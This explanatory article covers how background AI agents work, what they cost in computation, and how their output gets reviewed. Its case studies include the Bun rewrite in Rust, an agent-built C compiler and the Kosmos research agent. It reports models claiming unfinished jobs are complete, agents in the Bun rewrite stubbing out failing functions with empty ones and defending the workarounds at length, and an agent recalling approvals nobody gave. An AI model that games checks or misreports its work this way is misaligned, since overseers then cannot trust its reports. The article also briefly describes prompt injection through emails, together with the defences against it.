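# Background AI agents: long unprompted work, the computation it takes and how it is overseen

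## What a background agent is and how it works

A background agent is an AI system that carries out a task with many steps while its user does something else, then reports back. While a chatbot replies to each message and then waits, a background agent may search the web, edit files, run programs and test the results for minutes or hours before anyone looks at its work. Some do one job and stop. Others, which developers call always-on agents, keep their memory between tasks and start work in response to timers and outside events, such as an incoming email, as well as messages from the user.

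Programmers tried the idea in 2023, before there were products, by putting OpenAI's GPT-4 into loops that split a goal into subtasks and worked through them. Auto-GPT, the best known of these experiments, often repeated the same steps without making progress. Research tools followed in 2025, among them OpenAI's Deep Research, which reads web pages for several minutes and returns a report. In April 2026 Anthropic added "routines" to its programming agent, Claude Code. A schedule, a change in a code repository or a call from another program starts a routine, which runs on Anthropic's servers even when the programmer's laptop is closed (aicentral, *The Agentic Runtime*). *Nine agents now work while you sleep* (Dimache, 2026) lists nine such products as of late October, including OpenClaw, which people run themselves, and Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, which are for the general public.

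For any background agent, it matters how much computation it uses while its user is away and who checks its work. Both depend on how the agent is built.

### The model, the harness and the loop

The central part of a background agent is a language model, a program that takes in text and computes what text should come next. It reads and writes in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. Its context is everything it receives at one step, which consists of the instructions, the earlier steps and any results that have come back. Training produces the model. Each later use of the model takes further computation, called inference, and this is the computation a background agent uses.

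A model on its own only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, memory and permissions and calls it again after each step. A tool is a function the harness can run, such as opening a file, searching the web or creating an email draft. To use one, the model writes a short structured request with the tool's name and inputs.

For example, an agent might be given the task of finding out why a program fails one of its tests. The harness sends the model the task and a list of tools, and the model outputs a request to run the test. The harness runs it, adds the error message to the context and calls the model again. The model then outputs a request to open the file mentioned in the error message. Next it outputs a correction to the file, and then a request to run the test again. The loop ends when the model writes an answer with no tool request, or when the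 harness reaches a limit on steps or spending.

Simple software can do all of this. GenericAgent, an open-source agent, has nine tools and a central loop of 92 lines of code. Three of the tools read, write and edit files, two operate a web browser, two manage notes, one runs program code and one asks the user a question. Companies need more around the loop. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* mentions a place to run the code the model writes, credentials for the customer's data and sessions that staff can observe.

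The model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness has to supply the whole context at every step. The total number of tokens the model reads therefore grows faster than the number of steps. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 100,000 tokens on the hundredth call and 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 5 million, over all hundred calls. Caching avoids much of this repeated computation by storing the results for text the model has already read.

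Long tasks also fill up the model's context, even if it holds a million tokens, and models get worse well before they reach the limit, as Osmani (2026) writes in *Long-running Agents*, a survey for software engineers. Harnesses therefore cut and compress the text in the context. GenericAgent's is designed to keep it under 30,000 tokens. The harness removes the middle of long tool results, shortens older messages, deletes the oldest ones when the total exceeds the budget, and adds one-line summaries of the last 20 turns to each new message.

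Measures like these can become unnecessary when the model changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as its context filled, so Anthropic's engineers made the harness clear the context from time to time. aicentral reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did not do this, so the resets were no longer needed.

### Three meanings of "long-running"

Osmani points out that people use "long-running" to mean at least three different things. The first is a task that would take a skilled person many hours. Success then depends mostly on the model, and on whether it can recover from a mistake it made ten steps earlier. The second is long execution, in which a harness calls the model thousands of times over hours or days. The third is an agent that keeps an identity and a memory across tasks.

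An agent may run for a long time, do work that would take a person a long time, or retain information for a long time. These often go together, but an agent can do one without the others. A model may finish in ten minutes a job that would take a programmer an afternoon. A monitoring agent may run for a week and never do anything that would take a person more than a minute. An inbox assistant may have a year of notes on its user's habits without ever having worked for more than two minutes at a time.

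Long execution forces engineers to keep the state of the work outside the model. Osmani describes a simple way to do this, called the Ralph loop. A short script picks the next unfinished item from a task list, calls the agent, runs the tests, writes what happened into a progress file, updates the list and starts again. Every call begins with an empty context, so the agent relies on the files to learn what has already been done. To show how long agents could work by late 2025, he cites Anthropic's report that its own product coded autonomously for more than 30 hours in internal tests, including one run that produced a chat application of 11,000 lines.

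He also says that models grade their own work too generously and will report a job as complete when it is not, which matters a good deal when the user is away. He recommends writing testable conditions for "done" before the run starts and having a separate model or program judge the result.

### One day of an always-on agent

Always-on agents use the same loop. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents*, a developer guide published in November 2026, identifies five parts around the loop that make them different: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox. An invented example shows how these parts work together.

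Suppose an office manager has an agent with access to her email and calendar, and a supplier emails to ask whether Thursday's delivery can come on Tuesday. A small program records the email as an event in a database table called the event inbox. A second program, the worker, takes events from the table and keeps track of which ones the agent has dealt with. If the email service called the agent directly, two emails in the same second could start two competing runs, and a crash could lose a message.

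The worker starts a run, which is one stretch of work from the event that triggers the agent until the agent stops. The harness opens a session (the transcript of messages and tool calls), loads the agent's notes and gives the model the email. The model requests the calendar, which shows that the storeroom is closed on Tuesday morning, so the model drafts a reply that proposes the afternoon.

The manager has set an approval rule that lets the agent read and draft freely, but the harness must stop and ask her before anything goes to an outside address. She could instead have given a standing authorization, for example to accept any delivery change within the same week, and the reply would have gone out without her. The software project Grida has a strict written policy for unattended runs. Under it, an action that would normally require asking someone is either refused or returned as waiting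 for input, and the event that started the run never adds to the agent's authority.

Grida's developers also recommend narrower permissions for runs started by outside events than for runs started by a person. An outside event might be an email from a stranger, which may contain text that the model treats as an instruction, an attack that security engineers call prompt injection. Engineers at Anthropic describe an early design in which code from the model ran in the same container as the passwords, so an attacker could obtain them just by getting the model to read its own environment. The engineers have since separated the code from the passwords.

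The manager's agent puts the draft and a one-line question in the outbox, which delivers them to her phone. It then saves a note that the supplier asked for Tuesday, a reply is drafted and approval is pending. The agent needs this note because little else survives a shutdown. On the internet company Cloudflare's platform for such agents, data written to the program's database is kept, but variables in working memory and open network requests are lost, according to Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*.

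The Google tutorial *Build Long-running AI agents that pause, resume, and never lose context* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) describes an agent that guides a new employee through two weeks of paperwork. The agent keeps an explicit record of the current step instead of replaying its entire history at each run. Replaying thousands of turns uses up tokens, and the model loses track of which step it is on. After a three-day pause, it may also "remember" approvals that nobody gave.

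Before it stops, the manager's agent sets a timer for 3 p.m. because the supplier wants an answer today. In software from Docker, a company that makes tools for running programs in isolation, the scheduler only puts a stored instruction back into the loop at the set time. The model then acts on it with its normal tools and permissions. *Right on Schedule*, from the makers of the coding agent Amp, describes how agents can set such timers for themselves, for instance to check a long data job every ten minutes and message the user if it stalls.

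At 3 p.m. the manager has not replied. The timer starts a second run, the model reads the note, and the outbox delivers one reminder. Her approval at 3:20 is another event and starts a third run, which sends the email and updates the note.

If the three runs take six minutes in all, the agent is inactive for more than 99 percent of the day. It seems "always on" to her because it responds whenever something happens, but it does not run continuously, as Anthropic's guide also points out. Cloudflare calls such an agent "an entity that exists continuously but runs intermittently." After about two idle minutes, the platform shuts it down, and a web request, an email or an alarm starts it again. Cloudflare, which sells this service, calculates that 10,000 agents that are each active 1 percent of the time need about 100 running at any moment, whereas a conventional set-up would keep all 10,000 running.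 That figure is an average: if everyone schedules a summary for nine o'clock, far more than 100 will start at once. It also covers only the computers that host the agents. Inference requires additional computation, but only during runs.

The number of always-on agents is therefore a poor measure of how much computation they use, which depends on the number of runs and the tokens in each. Small choices, such as how often an agent checks for mail, have a large effect. Tom's Guide's *I built a Claude agent to manage my inbox* describes a simpler arrangement than the office manager's, in which Claude scans a Gmail account every hour and drafts replies that the user must review and send. That makes 24 runs a day, whether or not any mail has come. The article also mentions checking every five minutes for people whose bosses expect quick replies, which would make 288 runs a day. An agent that wakes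 only when an email arrives might need ten.

### Working without a prompt

In each of these runs, the harness sent the model a prompt, under conditions the manager had set weeks earlier. Most "unprompted" work by always-on agents is similar, in that a person specified the task in advance but isn't there when it starts.

GenericAgent goes further and can choose its own tasks when its user has given it nothing to do. A small script outside the agent checks a condition every six minutes by default and, when the condition holds, sends the agent a fixed text directing it to its procedure for independent exploration. Someone wrote that text and procedure, although nobody named a specific task.

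The procedure has the model propose tasks that would extend its stock of reusable skills, and gives each candidate a score:

S = 0.3 B + 0.2 D + 0.3 U + 0.2 I

Each term runs on a scale up to 10. B is high when the task falls in a category where the agent has few skills so far, and D is high when the task improves a skill that the agent uses often. The software computes both from its records. The model itself estimates the practical usefulness (U) and novelty (I) of its own ideas, and these two estimates carry half of the total weight. A task with B = 9, D = 2, U = 7 and I = 5 would score 6.2. The developers also added a correction that lowers a weight when highly rated skills go unused for a month, but they do not yet have the data to show that it works.

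The planning run may only write a task list, which must cover at least four categories of skill, and the work itself waits for the next run. Each run stops after 30 rounds. The agent must keep all the files it creates in a temporary directory, and the system's secrets and core source code are off limits. After repeated failures it must change its approach, and if that fails, it must stop and ask for human help. It ends each task with a written report that includes failed attempts, so the user can check what it did. How well these limits hold depends on the underlying software, because one of the nine tools runs program code, and an instruction in the prompt cannot by itself stop that code from opening a forbidden file.

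### How long a task can agents complete?

The usual yardstick for the length of task comes from METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take for the tasks that a model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve. In simplified form the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

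P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success declines and h is the horizon, since P is one half when t = h. With β = 1 and a horizon of four hours, the model would succeed on 80 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of sixteen-hour tasks. The horizon is not the time the model spends working, which may be far shorter. Nor is it a length at which anyone could rely on the model, since at that length it fails every second time.

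METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-5, a model from August 2025, at 214 minutes. That figure predates a March correction that lowered recent values by up to 20 percent. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached about 12 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart but gave only a lower bound, "at least 16 hours", and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it then had. To estimate h in the formula, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than h, including enough long ones that the model fails. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, the point where its success rate drops to half lies beyond the data, and a handful of results can move the estimate by hours.

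Shorter horizons also need careful interpretation. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. He found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model's horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as tenfold gains.

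METR revised its method on 20 November 2026, in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The post's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The revision adds tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially; on the original chart, the length of task had doubled every four months. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. METR had models design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

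That gap matters for background work because a program can check whether code passes its tests, but a research plan needs a knowledgeable reader to judge it. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's chart badly overstates what agents manage in real jobs, since benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a machine can grade. His best evidence is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often agents complete the company's research tasks unaided. For October, it puts their success rate at 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent on those that would take four to eight. On these figures the 50% horizon is at most a few hours, well short of the 12 hours that METR had measured for a model from February.

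The two numbers measure different things. OpenAI's staff estimated the human times, and the tasks come from one company's unusual work, where success ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam's claim about the level is better supported than the claim about the pace, at least at 50 percent reliability. The success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled from 23 percent since March. But an agent left alone at OpenAI in October with a four-to-eight-hour task could still be expected to fail about two times in three.

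## A large program rewritten by agents, and where the computation goes

OpenAI's estimates are for agents that each work on one long task without help. In May 2026, a group of agents finished a much larger job, which one engineer had divided into thousands of small tasks. Other agents and a large set of tests checked the results.

Agents moved Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and supervised the rewrite, estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year. He has an interest in the rewrite's success, since Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and he used an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. But the new version is in real use. In July the programmer Simon Willison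 (2026) searched his installed copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun, and found the names of 563 Rust source files in it.

### How the agents rewrote Bun

In Zig, programmers have to release memory themselves when a program has finished with it, and failing to do this correctly caused many of Bun's crashes. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run, rejects many of these mistakes.

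Sumner used about 50 workflows, which are scripts that hand out tasks from a list to agents. The first ones wrote a guide for translating Zig patterns into Rust. Later ones translated the 1,448 files, fixed the compiler errors, and worked through the failing tests. In a typical task, one agent wrote the code, two reviewed it for faults, and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. They caught, for example, code that compiled but would have freed the same memory twice.

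At peak, four workflows ran at once with 16 agents each, and the 64 agents wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute. None of this first draft worked. At one point the compiler listed about 16,000 errors, which the workflow grouped by package and divided among the agents.

Bun's tests are in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked on the Rust version exactly as they had on the Zig one. On Linux the suite has 60,624 tests, which make about 1.39 million checks. In two days the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. On 14 May the suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, with no test skipped or deleted, and Sumner made the Rust code Bun's main version.

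Sumner spent three hours discussing the translation guide with Claude and tried the process on three files before starting on the rest. For most of the 11 days he read what the agents produced, and when he found a fault he changed their instructions instead of the code. Two minutes into the first full pass, agents that shared a folder began to undo one another's changes, so he banned the commands responsible and gave each workflow its own copy of the program. Later, when their task was to make every package compile, agents replaced functions that had errors with empty ones and wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it, and the problem went away within hours.

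Sumner also read a good deal of the Rust code alongside the original, but the change added 1,009,272 lines. At 500 lines an hour, reading it once would take about 2,000 hours, or a working year. His confidence rested mainly on the tests and on checking that the reviewing agents caught real faults.

Bun's users and developers have since found 19 bugs that the rewrite introduced, all now fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the program performed a necessary action inside a check. Rust, unlike Zig, drops such checks from the finished version, so the feature worked for developers but broke for users. In another case, an agent left a temporary number in place, which lowered a limit on file names from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects exceeded it. The reviewing agents and the tests missed both bugs. Sumner counts 128 bugs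 in the last Zig version that the new version fixes.

Before the merge, the agents read 5.9 billion tokens of new input and 72 billion tokens from the cache, and wrote 690 million tokens. At Anthropic's list prices, this comes to about $165,000. This excludes Sumner's time, the machines that ran the tests, and the 11 rounds of security review since the merge.

### A compiler written from scratch

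Bun's agents had a working original to copy. Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a program that agents at Anthropic built without one three months earlier. Over two weeks, 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line C compiler without internet access. No agent coordinated the others. Each worked in a Ralph loop, with a new session for every task, and claimed tasks by writing small files into a shared folder.

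Carlini put most of his effort into the tests, because an unsupervised agent will solve whatever problem the tests define. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, the agents could divide them up. When they moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, all 16 ran into the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then had GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the kernel's files and the new compiler compile a random selection of the rest. If the resulting kernel failed, the problem was in the files compiled by the new compiler, so each agent could look for a different bug.

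The finished compiler can build Linux for three families of processor and passes 99 percent of most compiler test suites. It still relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all of GCC's optimizations switched off. Towards the end of the project, new features often broke old ones. Willison reports that Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and likened it to a competent textbook implementation. Carlini was uneasy about programmers releasing software they had never personally verified.

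Carlini's agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, for just under $20,000. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, that averages about a million tokens read and $10 spent per session. Sumner's agents read 39 times as many tokens but cost only about eight times as much. Carlini does not say how many of his input tokens came from a cache, so we can't work out from the two totals how much more computation Bun took.

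### Why a run costs more than a chat answer

A model's parameters are the numbers set by training. Processing one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, in which case only these active parameters count. With N active parameters, processing T tokens therefore takes about 2NT operations. Attention, the part of the computation that relates each token to the ones before it, adds more operations, and their number grows with the length of the context.

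An agent's harness sends the whole context again at every step. If a run starts with c tokens, adds d per step and takes n steps, the model reads

nc + dn(n − 1)/2

tokens in all. Because of the second term, doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the reading in a long run.

If a run starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions and adds 2,000 per step, the model's input over 200 steps totals 41.8 million tokens. The initial text accounts for 2 million of these and the added text for 39.8 million. Only 10,000 + 199 × 2,000 = 408,000 tokens are new, and the model has read the rest before. A model with 100 billion active parameters would need about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, excluding attention, to process the full input from scratch at every step, and about 8.2 × 10¹⁶ to process only the new text.

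The run is about 42,000 times as large as a short chat exchange of perhaps 1,000 tokens if we count all the tokens it reads, and about 400 times as large if we count only new tokens.

### What caching, shorter contexts and smaller models save

Those two multiples differ because of caching, which means only new tokens need the full computation. Cached tokens still require some computation, because each new token must attend to them, and their stored results take up memory on expensive chips.

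A cache also works only while the beginning of the context stays the same, and it expires. Anthropic charges for storage according to how long the cache lasts, and the shorter option is five minutes. With that option, the cache of an inbox assistant that runs once an hour expires between runs, so the assistant must process its instructions and notes again each time.

Shortening the context reduces how much the model reads, but can make caching less effective. Suppose the harness in the example deletes the oldest messages at every step to stay within 30,000 tokens. The model then reads 5.9 million tokens instead of 41.8 million. But each deletion changes the text near the beginning, so the stored results for everything after it can't be reused. The model has to process about 3.8 million tokens in full, nine times as many as with caching and no deletions. Dividing the work into ten runs of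 20 steps, each with a fresh context, keeps the context short and still allows caching.

| Arrangement of the same 200 steps | Tokens read | Tokens that need full computation |
|---|---|---|
| One run, no caching | 41.8 million | 41.8 million |
| One run with caching | 41.8 million | 0.41 million |
| One run with caching, oldest text deleted at every step | 5.9 million | 3.8 million |
| Ten runs of 20 steps with caching | 5.8 million | 0.48 million |

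Short runs also reduce the computation for attention, since no token has more than 48,000 others before it. They suit work that divides into separate parts, where a file or progress note can carry over what the next run needs. The Bun rewrite seems to have been work of this kind. Its agents read about 13 tokens in total for every new one, and the formula gives that ratio for runs of 13 to 26 steps.

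A smaller model needs fewer operations per token, but the saving shrinks if it fails more often. *AgentStop* (2026) compares two sizes of the open model Qwen3 in agents that answer questions on consumer devices. On the FRAMES question set, a failed attempt used 352 milliwatt-hours with the larger model and 98 with the smaller, but the larger model answered nearly three times as many questions correctly. On SimpleQA, which has simpler questions, its lead was only 17 percent. A harness could therefore save energy by sending simple lookups to the smaller model and multi-step questions to the larger one.

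Bills reflect these savings only loosely. In the Bun rewrite, 92 percent of the tokens were cached reads, so the total is about twelve times the number that needed full computation. Sumner does not itemize his $165,000. Prices of $10 per million tokens of new input, $50 for output and $1 for cached reads would give almost exactly that sum, and cached reads would then be the largest item, at $72,000. Output costs more than input because the model produces it one token at a time, which uses the chips less efficiently, although the number of operations per token is about the same. Companies rarely publish the number of active parameters in their commercial models, so outsiders cannot calculate the number of operations from the token counts.

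### How much more agents use than chat

The largest measured gaps between agents and ordinary model use are in token counts. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 real programming problems, four times each, and recorded every call. On average, an agent's task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code and 3,500 times as many as a single reasoning question. Most of the agents' tokens were input. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, cached reads were the largest cost in every phase of the work, even though one output token cost roughly 80 times as much as one cached token.

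These multiples count tokens again each time the model rereads them. If cached reads made up the same share as in the Bun rewrite, the factor of 1,200 would fall to about 100 when counting only tokens that need full computation. Total input grows with the square of the number of steps when each step adds a similar amount, although Bai and colleagues describe the growth as exponential.

Much of the token use did not improve results. Across the four runs of the same model on the same problem, the largest run used about twice as many tokens as the smallest, and in extreme cases up to 30 times as many. Success rates were highest at moderate token use. In the runs that used the most tokens, agents kept reopening and editing the same files. Agents also used more tokens on problems that no model solved, apparently because they could not recognize when to stop. The models' estimates of their own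 token use correlated with actual use at 0.39 at best and were usually too low, so a user who leaves a run unattended needs a spending limit.

*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collects 134 published estimates of energy use and converts them to a common basis, which covers the servers and the data centre's cooling and power supply. Its reference values are 0.34 watt-hours for a short chat answer, 4.7 for an answer with extended reasoning, and 150 for a task handed to a coding agent. The agent's task therefore uses about 440 times as much energy as the short answer and about 32 times as much as the reasoning answer.

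The value for agents is also the least reliable of the three, because two analysts calculated it from token counts and nobody measured it. Such calculations need an energy figure for each kind of token, which is hard to find. For its own estimate, *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) takes a published figure of 33.8 watt-hours for one long GPT-5 answer and divides it between input and output tokens, assuming that prices reflect computation.

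*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) measured the energy used by agents running on a local device. Attempts at power-system tasks used between 42 and 102 watt-hours, with a median of 79. The device drew nearly constant power, so energy use depended almost entirely on running time. One run succeeded after 80 minutes, while another, on a harder task, ran for 187 minutes until it had used up its token budget. These results are of the same order as Bahi's figure of 150, although a small device serving one agent differs too much from a data centre serving thousands of users for an exact comparison. Using more agents generally takes more energy. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compared direct questions with arrangements of one, two and four agents on five kinds of software task, and the lightest arrangements usually used the least energy.

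One agent task therefore takes orders of magnitude more computation than one short chat answer, probably between 100 and 1,000 times as much. Total demand need not rise by as much, because one agent task may replace dozens of chat answers and most people delegate few tasks a day.

### Who reads the code

More computation produces more code, and in most companies a person is supposed to check it. Programmers submit their work as pull requests, sets of changes that a colleague reviews before they become part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output of pull requests within a year, and the company set no limit on AI spending.

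By the tenth month, monthly pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. However, developers chose when to start, and two stricter methods gave smaller effects that were not clearly distinguishable from zero, so it is more certain that AI raised output than by how much. From July 2025 to April 2026, spending on Claude Code rose twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.7.

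Reviewers could not keep up with the company's pull requests. The total number grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so the number per reviewer doubled. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. Because the total also tripled, the number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39 to 21 percent, and the share that received automated review rose from 19 to 84 percent.

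He and colleagues found no sudden loss of quality. Developers did not withdraw a larger share of their changes than before, and bug fixes did not become more common after AI-written changes. Both measures would miss security holes and code that becomes hard to maintain, which can take years to cause trouble.

AI-written code can take people longer to review. At this company, such pull requests took about 20 percent longer from first human review to approval, though without more rounds of revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds with AI-generated code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, most pull requests that people and AI produced together closed without explicit review, and those from contributors with little stake in the code went through fastest.

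Review is only one of the stages between writing code and having software that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when AI tools were less widespread. Developers who used every generation of tools, up to agents that work alone, made 180 percent more commits, the small sets of changes programmers save as they work. These developers worked on 50 percent more projects but published only 30 percent more releases.

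Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with a model in which each stage combines the work arriving from the stage before, X, with human effort, H. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. With equal weights, chosen here for simplicity, the output of one stage is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Starting from X = H = 1, doubling the incoming work raises output by 21 percent. With human effort unchanged, even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26 percent. Using more computation to write code therefore soon adds little output unless agents also take over part of the later stages, as they did at He's company, where automated review spread.

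The study covers public projects and misses most software that companies write for their own use. It also examines four large app stores, where the number of new apps rose moderately overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any store. Demirer and colleagues cannot yet tell whether many of the additional apps are poor or people need longer to find the good ones.

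## Agents that read papers, run analyses and report back

Research agents can read hundreds of papers and analyse a dataset overnight, but someone who knows the field still has to check whether their conclusions are right, and this can take longer than the agents' own work. Research agents rarely have anything like the more than one million automatic checks that tested the code when agents rewrote Bun.

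Edison Scientific, a company spun out of the research organisation FutureHouse, released the research agent Kosmos in November 2025. In *Kosmos* (2025), Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, a team from Edison and the academic groups that first tried the agent, describe how it works and how often experts found it to be right.

### One run of Kosmos

A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a research question, then waits for up to 12 hours. In one run, researchers asked why cooling protects the brains of mice from injury. The dataset listed the amounts of many small molecules in the brains of 17 mice. In 11 of them, researchers had switched on a group of brain cells that lowers body temperature, then let six cool down and kept five warm. The other six mice were controls.

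Kosmos works in cycles. In each cycle it runs up to ten tasks in parallel, each assigned to one of two kinds of agent. Literature agents search for papers and read them. Analysis agents write and run code in a notebook, a document that keeps the code next to its results. Kosmos adds summaries of all the results to a shared record, which the developers call a world model, and uses it to choose the tasks for the next cycle. No single agent has to hold the whole project in its context, and a result from one line of work can redirect another. An average run has 166 analysis tasks and 36 literature tasks.

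In the mouse run, the first analyses checked that the groups were comparable and rescaled the measurements. Later analyses compared the groups and found the largest changes in nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. The raw materials for nucleotides had decreased while the finished nucleotides had increased, which would happen if the cells were recycling old material. A literature agent found papers that describe this recycling as a way for cells to save energy when they are cold or short of oxygen. Another analysis tested the alternative explanation, that the cells were making more nucleotides from scratch, and found no strong correlations to support it.

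The researchers who had collected the data had already reached the same conclusion in a manuscript that was not yet public. Nine of the 15 molecules that Kosmos ranked highest were also in the researchers' top 15, and the measured changes were almost identical. One of Kosmos's claims was stronger than the data supported, because the data recorded amounts at a single moment and only measurements over time could have ruled out the rival explanation.

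On average, Kosmos reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code in a run. At the end, it writes three or four reports in which every statement links to a notebook or a paper. In *Kosmos*, Edison's launch announcement, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) wrote that a run processes tens of millions of tokens and costs $200, a price they called heavily discounted.

### How much of a report holds up

To measure accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports that they considered representative. Scientists tested each statement with their own analysis or against the literature, without seeing Kosmos's code or citations, and confirmed 79.4 percent. The counts in the table are the whole numbers that fit the published percentages.

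| Kind of statement | Share confirmed | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Claim from the literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation combining the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |

With only 19 interpretations in the sample, their true accuracy rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 77 percent. Interpretations are also what a scientist most wants from such a run. Suppose a conclusion rests on two analysis results, one claim from the literature and one interpretation. If errors occur independently, the probability that all four are right is 0.855² × 0.821 × 0.579, or about 35 percent. If an interpretation was judged accurate only when everything it rested on was right, the probability is the 58 percent in the table. A report in which four statements in five are accurate can therefore have a conclusion that is about as likely to be wrong as right.

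Mitchener and colleagues think the interpretations do badly because Kosmos tends to treat a statistically significant result as a scientifically important one. It also overstates its claims and invents measures that are sound but hard to understand.

Edison's boldest claim was that one Kosmos run does six months of a scientist's work. Seven scientists who had supplied questions for Kosmos estimated how long its findings would have taken them, and six months was the average. Rodriques and Hinks concede that such estimates are "intrinsically suspect" and offer a second calculation. They allow 15 minutes per paper and two hours per analysis, which puts an average run at about 700 hours, or four months. But this measures the time needed to repeat everything Kosmos did, and a scientist who knew the field would probably not read 1,500 papers to answer one question. Their best evidence is that people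 had needed about four months for each of the three findings that Kosmos reproduced, although nobody recorded how much of that time they spent on the finding itself.

Longer runs brought diminishing returns, as the scientists' estimates of the work done only roughly doubled between the fifth and the twentieth cycle. According to Rodriques and Hinks, longer runs are also more likely to pursue meaningless correlations. In a run on Alzheimer's disease, the team generated reports after eight cycles and after 35, and found the earlier ones more coherent. They wrote new titles and summaries for these findings by hand before Kosmos produced the final report. Edison often runs Kosmos several times on the same question because the results vary, so a usable answer may cost several times the price of a run.

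Within weeks of the launch, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, independently tested three hypotheses that Kosmos had produced about how cells and tumours respond to radiation. For each, they checked whether the genes Kosmos had picked predicted the outcome better than thousands of genes picked at random.

One hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA-repair genes would respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a gene that protects against cancer. The correlation was weak and in the wrong direction, and three quarters of the random gene sets produced one at least as strong. Nusrat and Nusrat call the hypothesis false, but the data covered only four cell lines, too few to show that. With four, even a perfect correlation, positive or negative, occurs by chance one time in twelve.

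Another hypothesis named two genes whose activity before radiation was supposed to predict how breast cancer cells would react. One did no better than a typical random gene. The other, CDO1, had a correlation of 0.70 across 16 cell lines, which only 0.39 percent of random genes matched. Nusrat and Nusrat count this as a well-supported discovery, though they acknowledge that new data would be a better test. Kosmos had found CDO1 in the same data, and a search through thousands of genes will usually turn up a few strong correlations by luck.

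The remaining hypothesis was a score based on 12 genes, meant to predict whether prostate cancer would return after treatment. It put pairs of patients in the right order 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and did better than about 98 percent of random scores. But more than a third of random scores separated high-risk from low-risk patients just as strongly. Three hypotheses are too few to estimate an error rate, but all three came with fluent explanations, and a reader could not have told the good one from the bad one by the writing.

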